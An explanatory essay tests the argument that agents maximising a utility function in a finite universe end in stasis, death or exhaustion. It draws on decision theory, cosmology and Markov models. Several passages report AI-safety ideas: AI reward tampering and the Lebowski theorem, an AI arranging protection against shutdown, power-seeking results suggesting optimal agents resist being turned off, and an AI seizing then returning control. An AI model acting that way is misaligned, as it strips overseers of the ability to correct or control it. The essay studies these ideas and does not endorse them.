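# Do utility functions have a maximal state in a finite universe, and do agents therefore drift toward death or exhaustion?

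## What is the argument?

According to one argument about rational agents, an agent with fixed preferences in a finite universe will eventually reach the best state available to it and then stop. In some versions, the agent also dies or uses up the resources that kept it going. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal, a firm, or a computer program. The argument draws on the standard model in economics and decision theory, in which numbers represent an agent's preferences and the agent acts to get the highest number it can.

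No single author seems to have published the whole argument. Parts of it appear in Austrian economics, neuroscience, a mathematical model of how people settle into habits, and writing about the risks of artificial intelligence. The six-step version below is a reconstruction from those parts.

### The vocabulary

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Someone choosing dinner might rate fish at 3, soup at 2 and toast at 1. If the diner is just picking a dish, only the order matters, and ratings of 300, 20 and 1 would lead to the same choice. When the outcome is uncertain, the gaps between the ratings matter too. A coin toss between fish and toast averages 2 on the original ratings, so the diner is indifferent between the toss and soup for certain. On the ratings 300, 20 and 1, the diner prefers the toss. *Ethical Artificial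 Intelligence* (2014), a work on the design of AI agents, presents the theorem behind this. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences among lotteries, such as this coin toss, satisfy four consistency assumptions exactly when some utility function ranks the lotteries by their average utility.

A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, and a *history* is a sequence of states over time. In chess, the position on the board is a state, and the record of moves gives the game's history. A player who only wants to win cares about the last position, but one who wants to win beautifully cares about the history, because the last position doesn't show how the game went. Much of the later trouble with the argument comes from confusing states with histories.

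Utility is *bounded* when all its values lie between two fixed numbers. A bounded utility can still lack a highest value. If a basketball player misses her first free throw and makes every one after that, her success rate, which must lie between 0 and 1, is 1/2 after two shots, 2/3 after three and 3/4 after four. If she never stops shooting, it keeps rising without reaching 1. The number 1 is the *supremum* of her rates, the smallest number that none of them exceeds. A *maximum* is a supremum that some outcome actually reaches, so her rates have no maximum. If she stops after ten shots, they do have one, 9/10. Similarly, a *maximal state* is a state to which the agent prefers no other, and several states may tie.

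A *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. Someone with a factor of 0.9 per year treats £100 due next year as worth £90 now, and £100 due in two years as worth £81. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* uses a discount factor to value a history *h*. The value *v*(*h*) is the present utility *u*(*h*) plus the discount factor times the highest value the agent can expect from its next action. That later value includes the one after it, and so on, ending at step *T* if there are only *T* time steps.

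A *Markov decision process* is a model in which the current state and action fix the chances of the next state and the reward. Owning an old car is something like this. Each month the car is sound, rattling or scrapped, and the owner either repairs it or drives it as it is. A rattling car that is driven might have an 80 per cent chance of still rattling the next month and a 20 per cent chance of being scrapped, regardless of how it came to rattle. Scrapped is an *absorbing state*, which means that a car that enters it never leaves.

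Modellers usually treat death as an absorbing state. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), an agent dies when its energy reaches zero and then stays in the same state forever. Being dead still has a value in that model, and the modeller cannot freely choose the penalty for dying because the agent's preferences already imply one.

An *attractor* is a state or set of states that a system moves toward from many starting points and then stays in. For example, a ball released anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom. The essay *The ground of optimization* extends the idea to purposeful activity, such as a building crew that works from a blueprint and will finish the house even if someone pulls down a wall overnight. The crew's target is a set of arrangements, since many slightly different houses match one blueprint. An absorbing state is one that a system never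 leaves, but unlike an attractor, it doesn't have to draw the system in. A scrapped car stays scrapped, even if hardly any cars end up that way.

### The six steps

1. The universe has finitely many possible states, or at any rate finite resources.
2. So utility has a highest value.
3. Some state has that value.
4. A capable agent moves to that state.
5. Once there, the agent has no reason to act, because no change would be an improvement.
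6. So the agent ends in stasis, death or exhaustion.

The argument is tempting because steps 1 to 5 all hold in a toy case. A room has one lamp with three settings, and an agent in the room rates off 0, dim 1 and bright 2. Because there are only three states, there is a highest value, and the bright state has it. The agent turns the switch until the lamp is bright and then leaves it alone.

The toy case also assumes that the number of states is finite. Step 1 uses "or" to join two different claims, but a limited stock of energy or matter does not by itself limit the number of states. A single marble in a bowl can lie in infinitely many places if position varies continuously. The agent's utility depends on the lamp's states and ignores their history, so the agent cannot prefer a flickering lamp. Its goal is also *stationary*, meaning that it ranks outcomes the same way at every time. The argument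 depends on these two assumptions about the agent, but neither appears among the six steps.

### Three different endings

Step 6 runs together three outcomes that have little to do with one another.

The agent may stop changing the world, as someone stops changing a jigsaw after finishing it and leaving it on the table. It may cease to exist, as a honeybee does after it stings a person, whether or not the sting helped the hive. Or it may use up what it needs, as campers do if they burn all their firewood on the first night. The campers are then likely to be cold, still busy and far from the state they most prefer.

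Exhausting resources often brings death, and death ends activity. But an agent can become inactive without dying, or die with resources left over. Someone who stops after finishing a jigsaw, for example, is still alive and has food in the house. An agent that wants to keep a finished state for as long as possible even has a motive to save resources. So an argument that agents tend toward stasis does not by itself show that they tend toward death or exhaustion.

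The economist Ludwig von Mises described stasis without death in *Human Action* (1949). He argued that a person acts only when he feels some uneasiness and can imagine a better condition. A perfectly content man would have no incentive to change anything and "would simply live free from care." *The Mises Reader Unabridged* adds that action also requires some possibility of relieving the uneasiness, and concludes that "A perfect being would not act," which is step 5 almost word for word.

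Mises did not predict that anyone would reach this state. He thought humans could not conceive of a perfect being. In *The Chimera of a Perfect State of Mankind*, he held that people by nature never stop striving, so perfect conditions would reduce them to a "purely vegetative existence." But even that existence takes some upkeep, since a person free from care would soon get hungry.

### Versions that people have put forward

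The closest thing to the full argument is a passage in *A Map*, a 2015 blog post by Alexey Turchin, who writes about catastrophic risks. Turchin took the idea from a Russian-language blogger called "hitthelimit" and warned that the blogger would probably reject the simplified wording. The argument is that as an AI improves itself, its power to optimize grows quickly, until it can solve problems of any complexity in a finite time. It can therefore carry out any system of goals in a finite time, after which it stops. The blogger used this to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of alien civilizations, by arguing that any sufficiently complex AI halts. Turchin did not think it fully explained the paradox.

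This version reaches steps 4 to 6 without mentioning a finite universe or a highest utility. It relies instead on the claim that every goal is a task with an end. Turchin saw the obvious objection that many goals, explicitly or implicitly, take unlimited time to achieve. "Keep the museum open", for example, is never finished. Turchin answered that the AI might find a way to guarantee such a goal after it halts, as a museum's founder might leave an endowment. This answer supports the conclusion for goals that can be maintained without the AI, but it gives no reason to think that all goals can be.

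In Turchin's other example, everything possible already exists, so the number of paperclips is infinite and nothing can change it. An AI built to maximize paperclips might realize this and halt. Turchin called the argument simplistic and open to disproof. It is also nearly the reverse of the six steps, since the agent stops because the universe is *infinite* and no action changes the total.

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* later listed "late-stage AI halting" among many possible disasters. In this scenario, an AI halts after it has taken control of the world. It might halt for technical reasons, such as an atomic decay that flips a bit in the description of its goal, or because it has finished its task. It might tamper with its own reward function and lose interest in the outside world. It might conclude that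 no observed fact can justify any goal, that its own goals are therefore arbitrary, and stop. Or it might reason that if the universe ends, a goal like giving humans immortality is unreachable, and all effort toward it may have zero value.

Only the case of the finished task closely resembles the six-step argument. The tampering case is partly evidence against it, because Turchin and Denkenberger allow that such an AI might instead build larger and larger blocks of memory to hold an ever larger reward. An agent whose reward has no upper limit never reaches a maximal state. Their comparison with Alan Turing's halting problem is also looser than they make it sound. Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, but many particular programs are easy to predict.

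Turchin and Denkenberger worry about the effect on everyone else. If a single AI runs the infrastructure and then halts, everything it controls halts too, including people's brain implants. They give no figure for how likely this is, but they call late-stage halting "a low-probability event" and expect AI risk to peak earlier, between the first self-improving AI and AI's rise to global power.

Neuroscience has its own version of the argument, called the dark-room problem. Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things act to minimize surprise, meaning how improbable their sensations are. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the objection as a conversation. Thornton's character points out that an agent that minimizes surprise, and has no prior expectations about the world, should go to the nearest dark room and never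 move again. Friston's character replies that surprise depends on what the agent expects. A creature that has evolved to expect a rich and changing world finds a dark room surprising and leaves, while a cave animal stays because it expects darkness. In terms of utility, Friston's character accepts that there may be a best state but denies that it has to be a dull one.

Machines can still end up in something like the dark room. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), an independent researcher trained language-model agents on long tasks and gave them an extra reward at each step for predicting what they would observe next. The agents fell into predictable behaviour and the training collapsed, at every model size and every fixed bonus strength tested. The only schedule that avoided this was withdrawing the bonus early, at the right time. This is decent evidence that an optimizer will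 settle into a dead end when the reward favours one, but it has no bearing on whether every reward does.

The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* credits the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach with a joke, made in a tweet, that no superintelligent AI will bother with anything harder than hacking its own reward function. An AI built to make paperclips, for example, would edit its paperclip count rather than turn the solar system into paperclips. *The Lebowski theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that most AI safety researchers reject this, arguing that an agent that understands what winning at chess is will not count an edited scoreboard as a win. One commenter added that an AI caught hacking its reward would be switched off within days, so it would have to arrange protection first. An agent with maximal reward would therefore still have something to do.

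*Worthwhile-to-move behaviors as temporary satisficing without too many sacrificing processes* (2009) gives the most careful argument resembling steps 2 to 5, in mathematical form. Its agent moves from state to state only when the gain justifies the effort. If utility has an upper bound, every move takes some minimum effort and the space of states has no gaps, the agent's path converges from any starting point. If the agent also explores enough at each step and utility never drops suddenly at the limit of a path, the agent stops at that limit permanently. Each move must gain enough utility to justify its effort, and the upper bound limits the total gain. But the result depends heavily on the effort of moving, which the six steps leave out. The agent also stops where no further move is worth the effort, which need not be the best state.

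### Which steps are in dispute

Every step can be questioned, though not equally. Step 1 depends partly on physics. If the number of states is finite, steps 2 and 3 follow for a utility function on states, because any finite list of numbers has a largest. They become doubtful when only resources are finite, or when utility attaches to histories that can go on forever. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example of the latter, without discounting, in which the agent should take a certain action at some point, but taking it one step later is always better. There is then no best plan, just as there is no best year to drink a wine that improves every year forever.

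Step 4, the move to the best state, assumes that the agent keeps one goal long enough to get there. In the LessWrong discussion *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, some participants accept that an agent with a fixed goal would protect it, but ask why such an agent would arise. Others expect unstable goals to settle over time, because an agent with steadier goals has more influence on the future.

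A simpler doubt about step 5 is that an agent in its best state may have plenty of reason to act, because staying there may take work. A house at the perfect temperature in January stays that way only while someone feeds the stove.

There is an opposing argument to step 6. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a small Markov decision process in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Each room has two states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either state or switch between them. In the left room, it cannot stay in the upper state and can only leave and come back. A theorem shows that going right gives the agent more power than going left, and going left gives it more power than shutting down, where power is roughly how well the agent can do on average across many possible goals. Some researchers infer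 from such results that optimal agents would generally resist being turned off. However, an average over goals does not determine what an agent with one particular goal will do, and *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) finds that an agent's drive to preserve itself depends on the range of rewards it can receive.

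## Does every utility function have a highest-ranked state in a finite universe?

Every utility function has a highest-ranked state if "finite" means that the universe has finitely many possible states. If it means only that the universe has limited size or energy, only some utility functions have one.

### When the number of states is finite

Every utility function that gives a number to each of *n* states, where *n* is at least 1, has a maximum. To find one, we can go through the states in order, keeping the first and replacing the state we've kept whenever a later one has a higher number. After *n* − 1 comparisons, no state has a higher number than the one we kept. The proof doesn't depend on what the states contain or what the agent wants.

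Many states can share the top value. A room with ten on-off switches has 1,024 states, and an agent that only wants the first switch on gives the highest value to 512 of them. It can flick the other nine switches without lowering its utility. So an agent can keep acting while staying in its highest-ranked states, which counts against step 5.

Even without a utility function, an agent has a maximal option in every non-empty finite set exactly when its preferences are acyclic. Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*, call preferences acyclic when no chain of strict preferences leads from an option back to itself. If we start at any option and keep moving to one the agent prefers, acyclic preferences never lead back to an earlier option, so in a finite set we must stop, and we stop at a maximal option. Conversely, a diner who prefers fish to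 soup, soup to toast and toast to fish has no maximal option among the three, because for each one, the diner prefers another.

Acyclicity is a weaker condition than transitivity. If a diner with transitive preferences prefers fish to soup and soup to toast, they must also prefer fish to toast. If the diner's preferences are only acyclic, they might have no preference between fish and toast, but fish would still be maximal because they prefer neither soup nor toast to it.

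### Maximal but not best

An agent has incomplete preferences if it has no view about some pairs of options. For such an agent, a maximal option need not be a best one. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls an option optimal, or best, if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. In his example, a man named Ashraf can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh, where nobody would die, or from killing a thousand people somewhere else, but not both. Even after reasoning as far as he can, Ashraf may be unable to judge either choice at least as good as the other. Both are then maximal and neither is best, though he can still reject many worse options.

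Being unable to rank two options is different from ranking them equally. In *Optimization and Maximization*, Gray gives the example of someone who can save a life, win some money, or win a larger sum. She prefers the larger sum to the smaller but cannot rank saving the life against either. If saving the life tied with both sums, the sums would have to tie with each other, but she prefers the larger one. Saving the life and winning the larger sum are both maximal, and there is no best option. No single utility function can represent her preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

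*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* claims that incomplete or intransitive preferences cannot support the choice of a most preferred outcome. This is roughly right about best outcomes, which such preferences don't guarantee, but too strong about maximal ones. Sen illustrates this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it cannot work out which is better. Either haystack is a maximal choice because the donkey doesn't prefer the other, so it should eat one of them.

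A weaker form of step 3 therefore still holds when preferences are incomplete, since there is still some state to which the agent prefers no other. But incomplete preferences can make step 4 much vaguer. Nishimura and Ok describe a person who cannot rank any of four alternatives, so all four are maximal. An observer who knows that this person will choose a maximal alternative still has no information about which one it will be.

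### Infinitely many states in a finite space

A marble in a bowl has infinitely many possible positions, so we can't find the highest-ranked one by checking them one by one. With infinitely many states, a utility function may have no maximum.

A walker follows a path one kilometre long that ends at the edge of a cliff. The view improves all the way, so the walker's utility at distance *t* is *U*(*t*) = *t* for every *t* below 1. At *t* = 1 the ground gives way and *U*(1) = 0. The path is finite and the utilities all lie between 0 and 1, but no position is best, because none reaches the supremum of 1. From any *t* below 1, the walker would do better at (1 + *t*)/2, halfway from there to the edge.

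The *extreme value theorem* rules this out under certain conditions, because it guarantees a maximum for any upper semicontinuous function on a non-empty compact set. When finitely many coordinates describe a state, a set of states is *compact* if it has limited extent and includes all its boundary points. The proof relies on the fact that any endless sequence of states in a compact set has a subsequence that closes in on some state in the set. A utility function is *upper semicontinuous* if it never drops suddenly at a limit. When states close in on a state *x*, the utility of *x* must be at least as high as any value that their utilities approach. The function can still rise suddenly, so a stamp collector can value the complete set far above a set with one stamp missing.

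The proof starts with a sequence of states whose utilities approach the supremum, or grow without bound if there is no supremum. By compactness, some subsequence converges to a state *x*. By upper semicontinuity, the utility of *x* is at least the limit of the utilities along that subsequence. Since *x* has finite utility, the utilities cannot grow without bound, so *x* has the highest utility.

The cliff path is compact, but its utility drops at the edge. Removing the edge point removes the drop, but then the path is no longer compact, and still no point on it has the highest utility. Utility can also be unbounded on a finite path. If *U*(0) = 0 and *U*(*t*) = 1/*t* for 0 < *t* ≤ 1, utility rises without limit as *t* approaches 0, so step 2 fails along with step 3.

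Here too, the result holds for preferences without numerical utilities. Bergstrom (1975), in *Maximal elements of Acyclic Relations on Compact Sets*, proved that a continuous acyclic preference relation has a maximal element on any compact set. One proof reduces the claim to the finite case. Suppose every state is worse than some other state. By continuity, if the agent prefers *y* to *x*, it also prefers *y* to every state close enough to *x*. Compactness then lets us pick finitely many states such that every state in the set is worse than at least one of them. But a finite collection has a maximal member, which would also have to be worse than something in the collection, a contradiction.

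The cliff example arguably does little to help an opponent of the argument. A walker who stops a metre from the edge has a utility of 0.999. Whenever utility has an upper bound, some state comes within any chosen margin of the supremum, and an agent could settle there. And if the walker can only control her position to the nearest centimetre, she has about 100,000 places to choose from, so one of them is best.

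### Quantum states

Real matter obeys quantum mechanics, which gives even very small systems infinitely many states. The *dimension* of a quantum system is the largest number of states that a single measurement can tell apart with certainty. An electron's spin has dimension 2, because a measurement along a chosen direction finds it either up or down. Before the measurement, the spin can be in a combination of the two, described by complex numbers *a* and *b* with |*a*|² + |*b*|² = 1. The chance of finding the spin up is |*a*|², which can be any number from 0 to 1, so there are infinitely many states.

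These states nevertheless form a compact set. Describing a state of a system of dimension *d* takes *d* complex numbers, or 2*d* real ones. The squares of these real numbers add up to 1, so each number is between −1 and 1. If a sequence of states converges, the squares still add up to 1 at the limit, so the limit is also a state. By the extreme value theorem, every continuous utility function on these states has a maximum.

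For example, suppose an agent values spin up at 10 and spin down at 4. Its average utility is 10|*a*|² + 4|*b*|², which equals 4 + 6|*a*|². This reaches its maximum of 10 when the spin is certain to be up.

An agent could have the same utilities except for a value of 0 when the spin is exactly up, which recreates the cliff. But this would be a strange preference, because two quantum states that are close enough together give almost the same probabilities for every possible measurement. The agent could hardly ever tell a state it valued highly from the one it valued at 0. Continuity is therefore a reasonable assumption, although logic doesn't require it.

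The guarantee can fail when the dimension is infinite. The textbook model of a vibrating spring has infinitely many energy levels and no highest one, so an agent that always prefers a higher level has no highest-ranked state. A limit on the available energy would leave finitely many levels, one of which would be the highest. Whether the universe as a whole imposes such a limit is a question for physics.

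### Physical limits on the number of states

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* assumes that the universe is finite and argues that finite sets are adequate "for our finite universe." *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) is more careful and leaves open whether the space of possibilities is finite in the part of the universe that people can affect.

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?*, try to settle the question, beginning with economic growth. At 2 per cent a year, world output would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times as large in 100,000 years. But the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so in that time humanity could use at most the matter of this galaxy. Even if all that matter immediately became people who each produced a million dollars' worth of goods a year, the return on humanity's present wealth would average only about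 0.08 per cent a year over the whole period. Later growth is also limited, because the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and compound growth at any fixed rate eventually exceeds that.

Economists often assume that, whatever someone has, something slightly different would be better. Sandberg and Manheim accept this as a local rule. For example, more blueberries are better until their volume becomes absurd.

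Sandberg and Manheim argue more broadly that the reachable universe can hold only a finite amount of information. The universe is expanding so fast that even light leaving Earth now will never reach galaxies more than about 14.5 billion light-years away. By the *Bekenstein bound*, a sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most 2π*RE*/ħ*c* of information, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. Packing more information into the same space takes more energy, and enough energy in one place collapses into a black hole. They calculate a limit of 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits for the Milky Way and 8.3 × 10¹²¹ bits for the reachable universe.

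Each extra bit doubles the number of distinguishable states, so the reachable universe has at most 2 to the power of 8.3 × 10¹²¹ states, a number with about 2.5 × 10¹²¹ digits. For the visible universe, which is larger, Sandberg and Manheim put the number of quantum states at about *e* to the power of 10¹²³. These figures make sense only as counts of the states that a measurement could tell apart, which give the dimension of the state space. Those states can be combined in infinitely many ways. A finite dimension is still enough for a maximum if utility is continuous, but the infinitely many combinations weaken Sandberg and Manheim's simpler claim that the best state is only finitely many steps above the worst.

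They also allow that space might be truly continuous, with noise preventing anyone from storing infinite information in it. The marble would then have infinitely many positions, but an agent could distinguish only finitely many of them. A utility function that depends only on distinguishable differences would still have a maximum, though one that depends on the marble's exact position might not.

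If a utility function ranks histories, time must also be limited to guarantee that one is best. A lamp with three settings has 81 possible histories over four nights, so at least one of them is best, but over endless nights it has infinitely many, and there may be no best one. Sandberg and Manheim argue that useful time will run out because protons will decay, black holes will evaporate, and the remaining particles will drift too far apart to affect one another. Proton decay is a prediction, so this argument is less secure than the bound on storage. They add that a system can perform at most about 6 × 10³³ operations per second for each joule of energy.

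Some people hold that certain goods are infinitely better than others, so that no number of bananas is worth a human life. Sandberg and Manheim reply that finite numbers can represent this ranking in a finite universe. Suppose one life outranks any number of bananas, one banana outranks any number of blueberries, and there is room for at most *M* of each. Give each blueberry a value of 1 and each banana a value of *M* + 1. They assign a life a value of *M*² + 1, which is slightly too low. If *M* is 1, a life scores 2, while a banana and a blueberry together score 3. Raising the value of a life to (*M* + 1)² fixes this, since a life then scores 4. Their conclusion still holds with this correction.

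The more serious objections are to the physics. Sandberg and Manheim concede that current theories may be wrong, but they point out that new physics has tended to add limits. Relativity, for example, forbids speeds that Newton's mechanics allowed. This pattern comes from a handful of scientific revolutions, so it is modest evidence about the next one.

*The Upper Limit of Value*, a discussion of their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes several possible ways around the limit. People might be able to influence the birth of new universes. An infinite universe might contain infinitely many copies of each person, all making the same choice. Or this world might be a simulation inside a universe with different laws. Another commenter put the chance that physics is wrong about finiteness above 0.1 per cent, and argued that this is enough to make expected value infinite. Manheim answered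 that physics would have to be wrong in very specific ways, and that pursuing those possibilities would mean neglecting the huge finite value that almost certainly exists. His answer is advice about what to pursue and doesn't rule the possibilities out.

However, a state of infinite value can still be the highest-ranked state. If the only options are heaven and a sandwich, heaven ranks highest even if its value is infinite. There is no highest-ranked state only when every state has a better one.

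### If dark energy is changing

The limit on reachable matter depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Let *a*(*t*) be the scale of the universe at time *t*, with today's scale equal to 1. Measured on today's scale, light leaving now can travel at most *c* times the integral of 1/*a*(*t*) from now on. If *a* grows in proportion to time, the integral is infinite, and light eventually reaches everything. If *a* grows as a higher power of time, or exponentially, the integral is finite.

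The dividing line corresponds to *w* = −1/3, where *w* is the ratio of pressure to energy density in whatever dominates the universe. Sandberg and Manheim's argument requires *w* to stay below that. Constant dark energy has *w* = −1, well below the line. In 2021 they wrote that there was no evidence for or against a changing *w*, but there is now some evidence that it changes.

Much of it comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that the analysis of DESI's first three years of data suggested that dark energy is weakening. Cosmologists describe such a change with the formula *w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*), in which *w*₀ is today's value of *w* and *w*ₐ measures the change. Constant dark energy means *w*₀ = −1 and *w*ₐ = 0. *Supernovae Unite* (2026) combines 2,884 probable supernovae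 with galaxy maps and the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. It finds *w*₀ = −0.861 and *w*ₐ = −0.60.

Physicists measure the strength of this evidence in sigmas. If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a three-sigma discrepancy about once in 370 tries, and a five-sigma one, the usual standard for a discovery, about once in 1.7 million. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026), a review, reports up to 4.2 sigma, with the result depending heavily on which supernova catalogue the analysis uses. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO*, got between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma with different catalogues and formulas.

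Some of the evidence does not depend on supernovae, though. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, found 3.0 sigma with all their data and 2.6 sigma without supernovae. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) treats 3.1 sigma, from DESI and the microwave background alone, as the most robust figure.

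Astronomers disagree about how to interpret this. Schilling quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced", while the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that the DESI team's interpretation is wrong. More data may settle the question, but some kinds of data probably won't be enough. According to *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (2026), galaxy maps and the microwave background would reach only 3.9 sigma even if DESI's survey continues, so the paper proposes a programme of new supernova observations.

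Even if dark energy is changing, *w* is still far below −1/3 today. With the *Supernovae Unite* values, the formula implies that *w* would rise above −1/3 when the universe is about 1.9 times its present scale. But the formula summarizes the past and is a poor guide to the distant future, because *w* would rise without limit if the formula were extended far enough.

If dark energy does fade, the expansion might slow enough for light, and so in principle travellers, to reach ever more matter. The reachable universe would be finite at every date but would grow without limit, so an agent that always wanted more matter would have no highest-ranked state. Sandberg and Manheim think this is unlikely to lead to infinite value, because protons would also have to last and several other predictions about the far future would have to be wrong. Alternatively, gravity might reverse the expansion, leading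 to a "Big Crunch" that would limit the time available. Schilling describes this as a remote possibility.

### Which state, and can the agent have it?

Even when a highest-ranked state exists, it could be any state. For any given state, a utility function that assigns it 1 and every other state 0 ranks it first. The highest-ranked state might be an empty universe for one agent and a crowded concert hall for another. Concluding that an agent drifts toward death or exhaustion therefore requires facts about what that agent wants, not just the existence of a maximum.

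The agent may also be unable to reach the highest-ranked state. Someone who most wants her grandmother's vase intact cannot have that once the vase is in pieces. The states she can still reach form a smaller set, and if that set is finite, it also has a maximum, perhaps the vase with its pieces glued together. Her next action can shrink the set further, for instance if she throws the pieces away.

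An agent that reaches a state may also be unable to stay in it. A juggler might most prefer the moment when all five balls are in the air, but gravity ends that moment in less than a second. Some closed systems eventually return close to an earlier state, but they need not stay there. The proof for a finite list uses only the states' utilities, not the laws of motion, so the highest-ranked state can be brief, like the juggler's moment, or lasting, like a lamp that stays on.

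## Would an agent go to its highest-ranked state and stay there?

An agent would go to its highest-ranked state and stay there if it could reach and keep that state, and if it judged its life by how good each moment was. If any of these conditions fails, the agent may only pass through that state or never go there.

### When utility ranks histories

A utility function can rank histories, meaning whole sequences of states, rather than single states. For example, someone who loves a symphony values the sequence of sounds more than the best chord held for the same length of time. The maximum of such a function is a history, which need not contain any special state or end in one.

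This can happen even with the three-setting lamp. Suppose an agent controls the lamp for four nights, and its utility is the number of nights on which the setting differs from the night before. The highest possible utility is 3. Of the 81 possible histories, 24 reach it, because there are three choices for the first night and two for each night after that. No setting appears in all 24, and none of them has the same setting two nights in a row, so an agent that achieves the maximum never settles on one setting.

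In *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes separates preferences about future states from all other preferences, including those about what happens along the way. His example is a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, pays another cent to swap it back, and keeps going. The customer is wasting his money if he cares only about which pizza he ends up eating, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run to and from the kitchen.

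Byrnes is interested in this distinction because people may want to remain in control of a powerful AI. An AI could take control away from people and give it back years later. A ranking of final states would rank this history the same as one in which people never lost control, unless the two histories end differently. Byrnes adds that an agent can have both kinds of preference. Someone may want to be rich at sixty and also to cheat nobody on the way.

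Even an agent that cares only about a future state may have no reason to stay in it. Byrnes imagines an AI that ranks the possible states of the world at midnight on 1 January 2050. It aims for the highest-ranked state at that moment and has no preference about the minute after. An agent has a reason to stay only if its utility function also counts later moments.

### Writing the past into the state

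A defender of the six steps might try to replace histories with states that each include a record of the past. A commenter on Byrnes's post imagines a logbook that lists every event as it happens. An agent that ranks histories could then rank the logbook's possible contents instead, and the best history would correspond to a best state.

But the agent couldn't stay in that state and keep the book accurate, because the next event would add a line. A finite book would also fill up and then no longer record the whole history. Byrnes also points out that an agent able to tamper with the book would simply write in the history it prefers.

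No book is needed if the laws of physics are reversible, because the exact state of the universe at midnight on 1 January 2050 then fixes everything that happened before. Ranking the states at that moment is then equivalent to ranking the histories that lead up to it. Byrnes accepts this but considers it an irrelevant technicality. It would turn a simple preference for telling the truth now into an unfathomably complicated preference about the arrangement of atoms in 2050. The equivalence doesn't support the six steps either, because the ranking covers nothing after midnight.

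### Can a ranking of histories fit any behaviour?

One objection to this is that a ranking of histories can explain any behavior, because an agent can act in any way at all and still perfectly satisfy its preferences about histories. Byrnes credits the point to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who made it in the 2018 post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

Any behaviour maximizes some utility function over histories. Suppose a man hops around a car park on one leg until he falls over. In a world without chance, we can give utility 1 to the history containing exactly those hops and that fall, and 0 to every other history, so he has maximized his utility. If chance plays a part, we can give 1 to every history in which he always does what he would in fact do in the circumstances, and 0 to the rest. No behaviour could show that an agent lacks such a utility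 function, so we can't predict anything from the fact that it has one.

The objection is correct, but it weakens the six steps more than it weakens the reply. The six steps are supposed to show that an agent ends in stasis because it has a utility function. If every possible behaviour, including endless activity, fits some utility function, then having one cannot imply stasis. A defender of the six steps needs a further premise about what the agent wants, such as that it values only the state of the world at each moment.

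That premise may be true of some agents. For instance, trainers who reward a machine only for its final results may produce one that cares mostly about results. Byrnes himself expects powerful future AIs to have preferences about the distant future, alongside other preferences. But these claims are about how particular agents come to be, and they need their own evidence.

Even if a defender excludes contrived utility functions like the hopping man's and considers only simple ones, some of those rank histories. For example, "change the lamp as often as possible" is about as simple as "keep the lamp bright", but only the second leads an agent to stay in one state.

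### A best state that the agent never visits

An agent may avoid its highest-ranked state even if it cares only about how good each moment is. Consider a singer who can work in four places:

- A gala, *P*, pays 10 but strains her voice, so she earns 0 on each of the next two nights.
- A restaurant, *Q*, pays 6 and will have her every night.
- A wedding, *M*, pays 9, but she can take it only if she sings at a café, *N*, for 5 the next night.

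Otherwise she can move freely between places. She ranks each night by its pay and each history by its long-run average pay.

| Plan | Pay over six nights | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gala whenever possible | 10, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | 20 | 3.33 |
| Restaurant every night | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 36 | 6 |
| Wedding and café in turn | 9, 5, 9, 5, 9, 5 | 42 | 7 |

Mixing the plans cannot beat the third one. Any long sequence of nights splits into three kinds of block, which are a gala with its two silent nights, a single restaurant night, and a wedding with its café night. These blocks average 3.33, 6 and 7 per night, so no combination averages more than 7. The singer's best long-run plan is to alternate between *M* and *N* forever and never visit *P*, her highest-ranked state.

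Steps 1 to 3 of the argument hold here, since there are finitely many states and one of them has the highest value. Step 4 fails because the gala has downsides that aren't reflected in its pay. Even if the singer cared about nothing but galas, she could sing at one only every third night, so she couldn't stay in that state.

If she knows when she will retire, the gala is back in her best plan. With seven nights left, that plan is three rounds of wedding and café followed by the gala, for a total of 52. The two silent nights fall after she retires, so she loses nothing by them. However many nights are left, the best plan puts the gala on the last one. A finite lifetime can therefore lead an agent to finish in its highest-ranked state, though this agent gets there only on the last night and so cannot stay.

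### What finite models guarantee

The singer's problem is a small Markov decision process. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if the choice depends only on the current state, and deterministic if the choice is never random. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) starts from the standard result that every finite Markov decision process has a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal for the long-run average payoff. The agent therefore gains nothing by remembering how it reached its current state, as long as the payoffs depend only on the current state and action.

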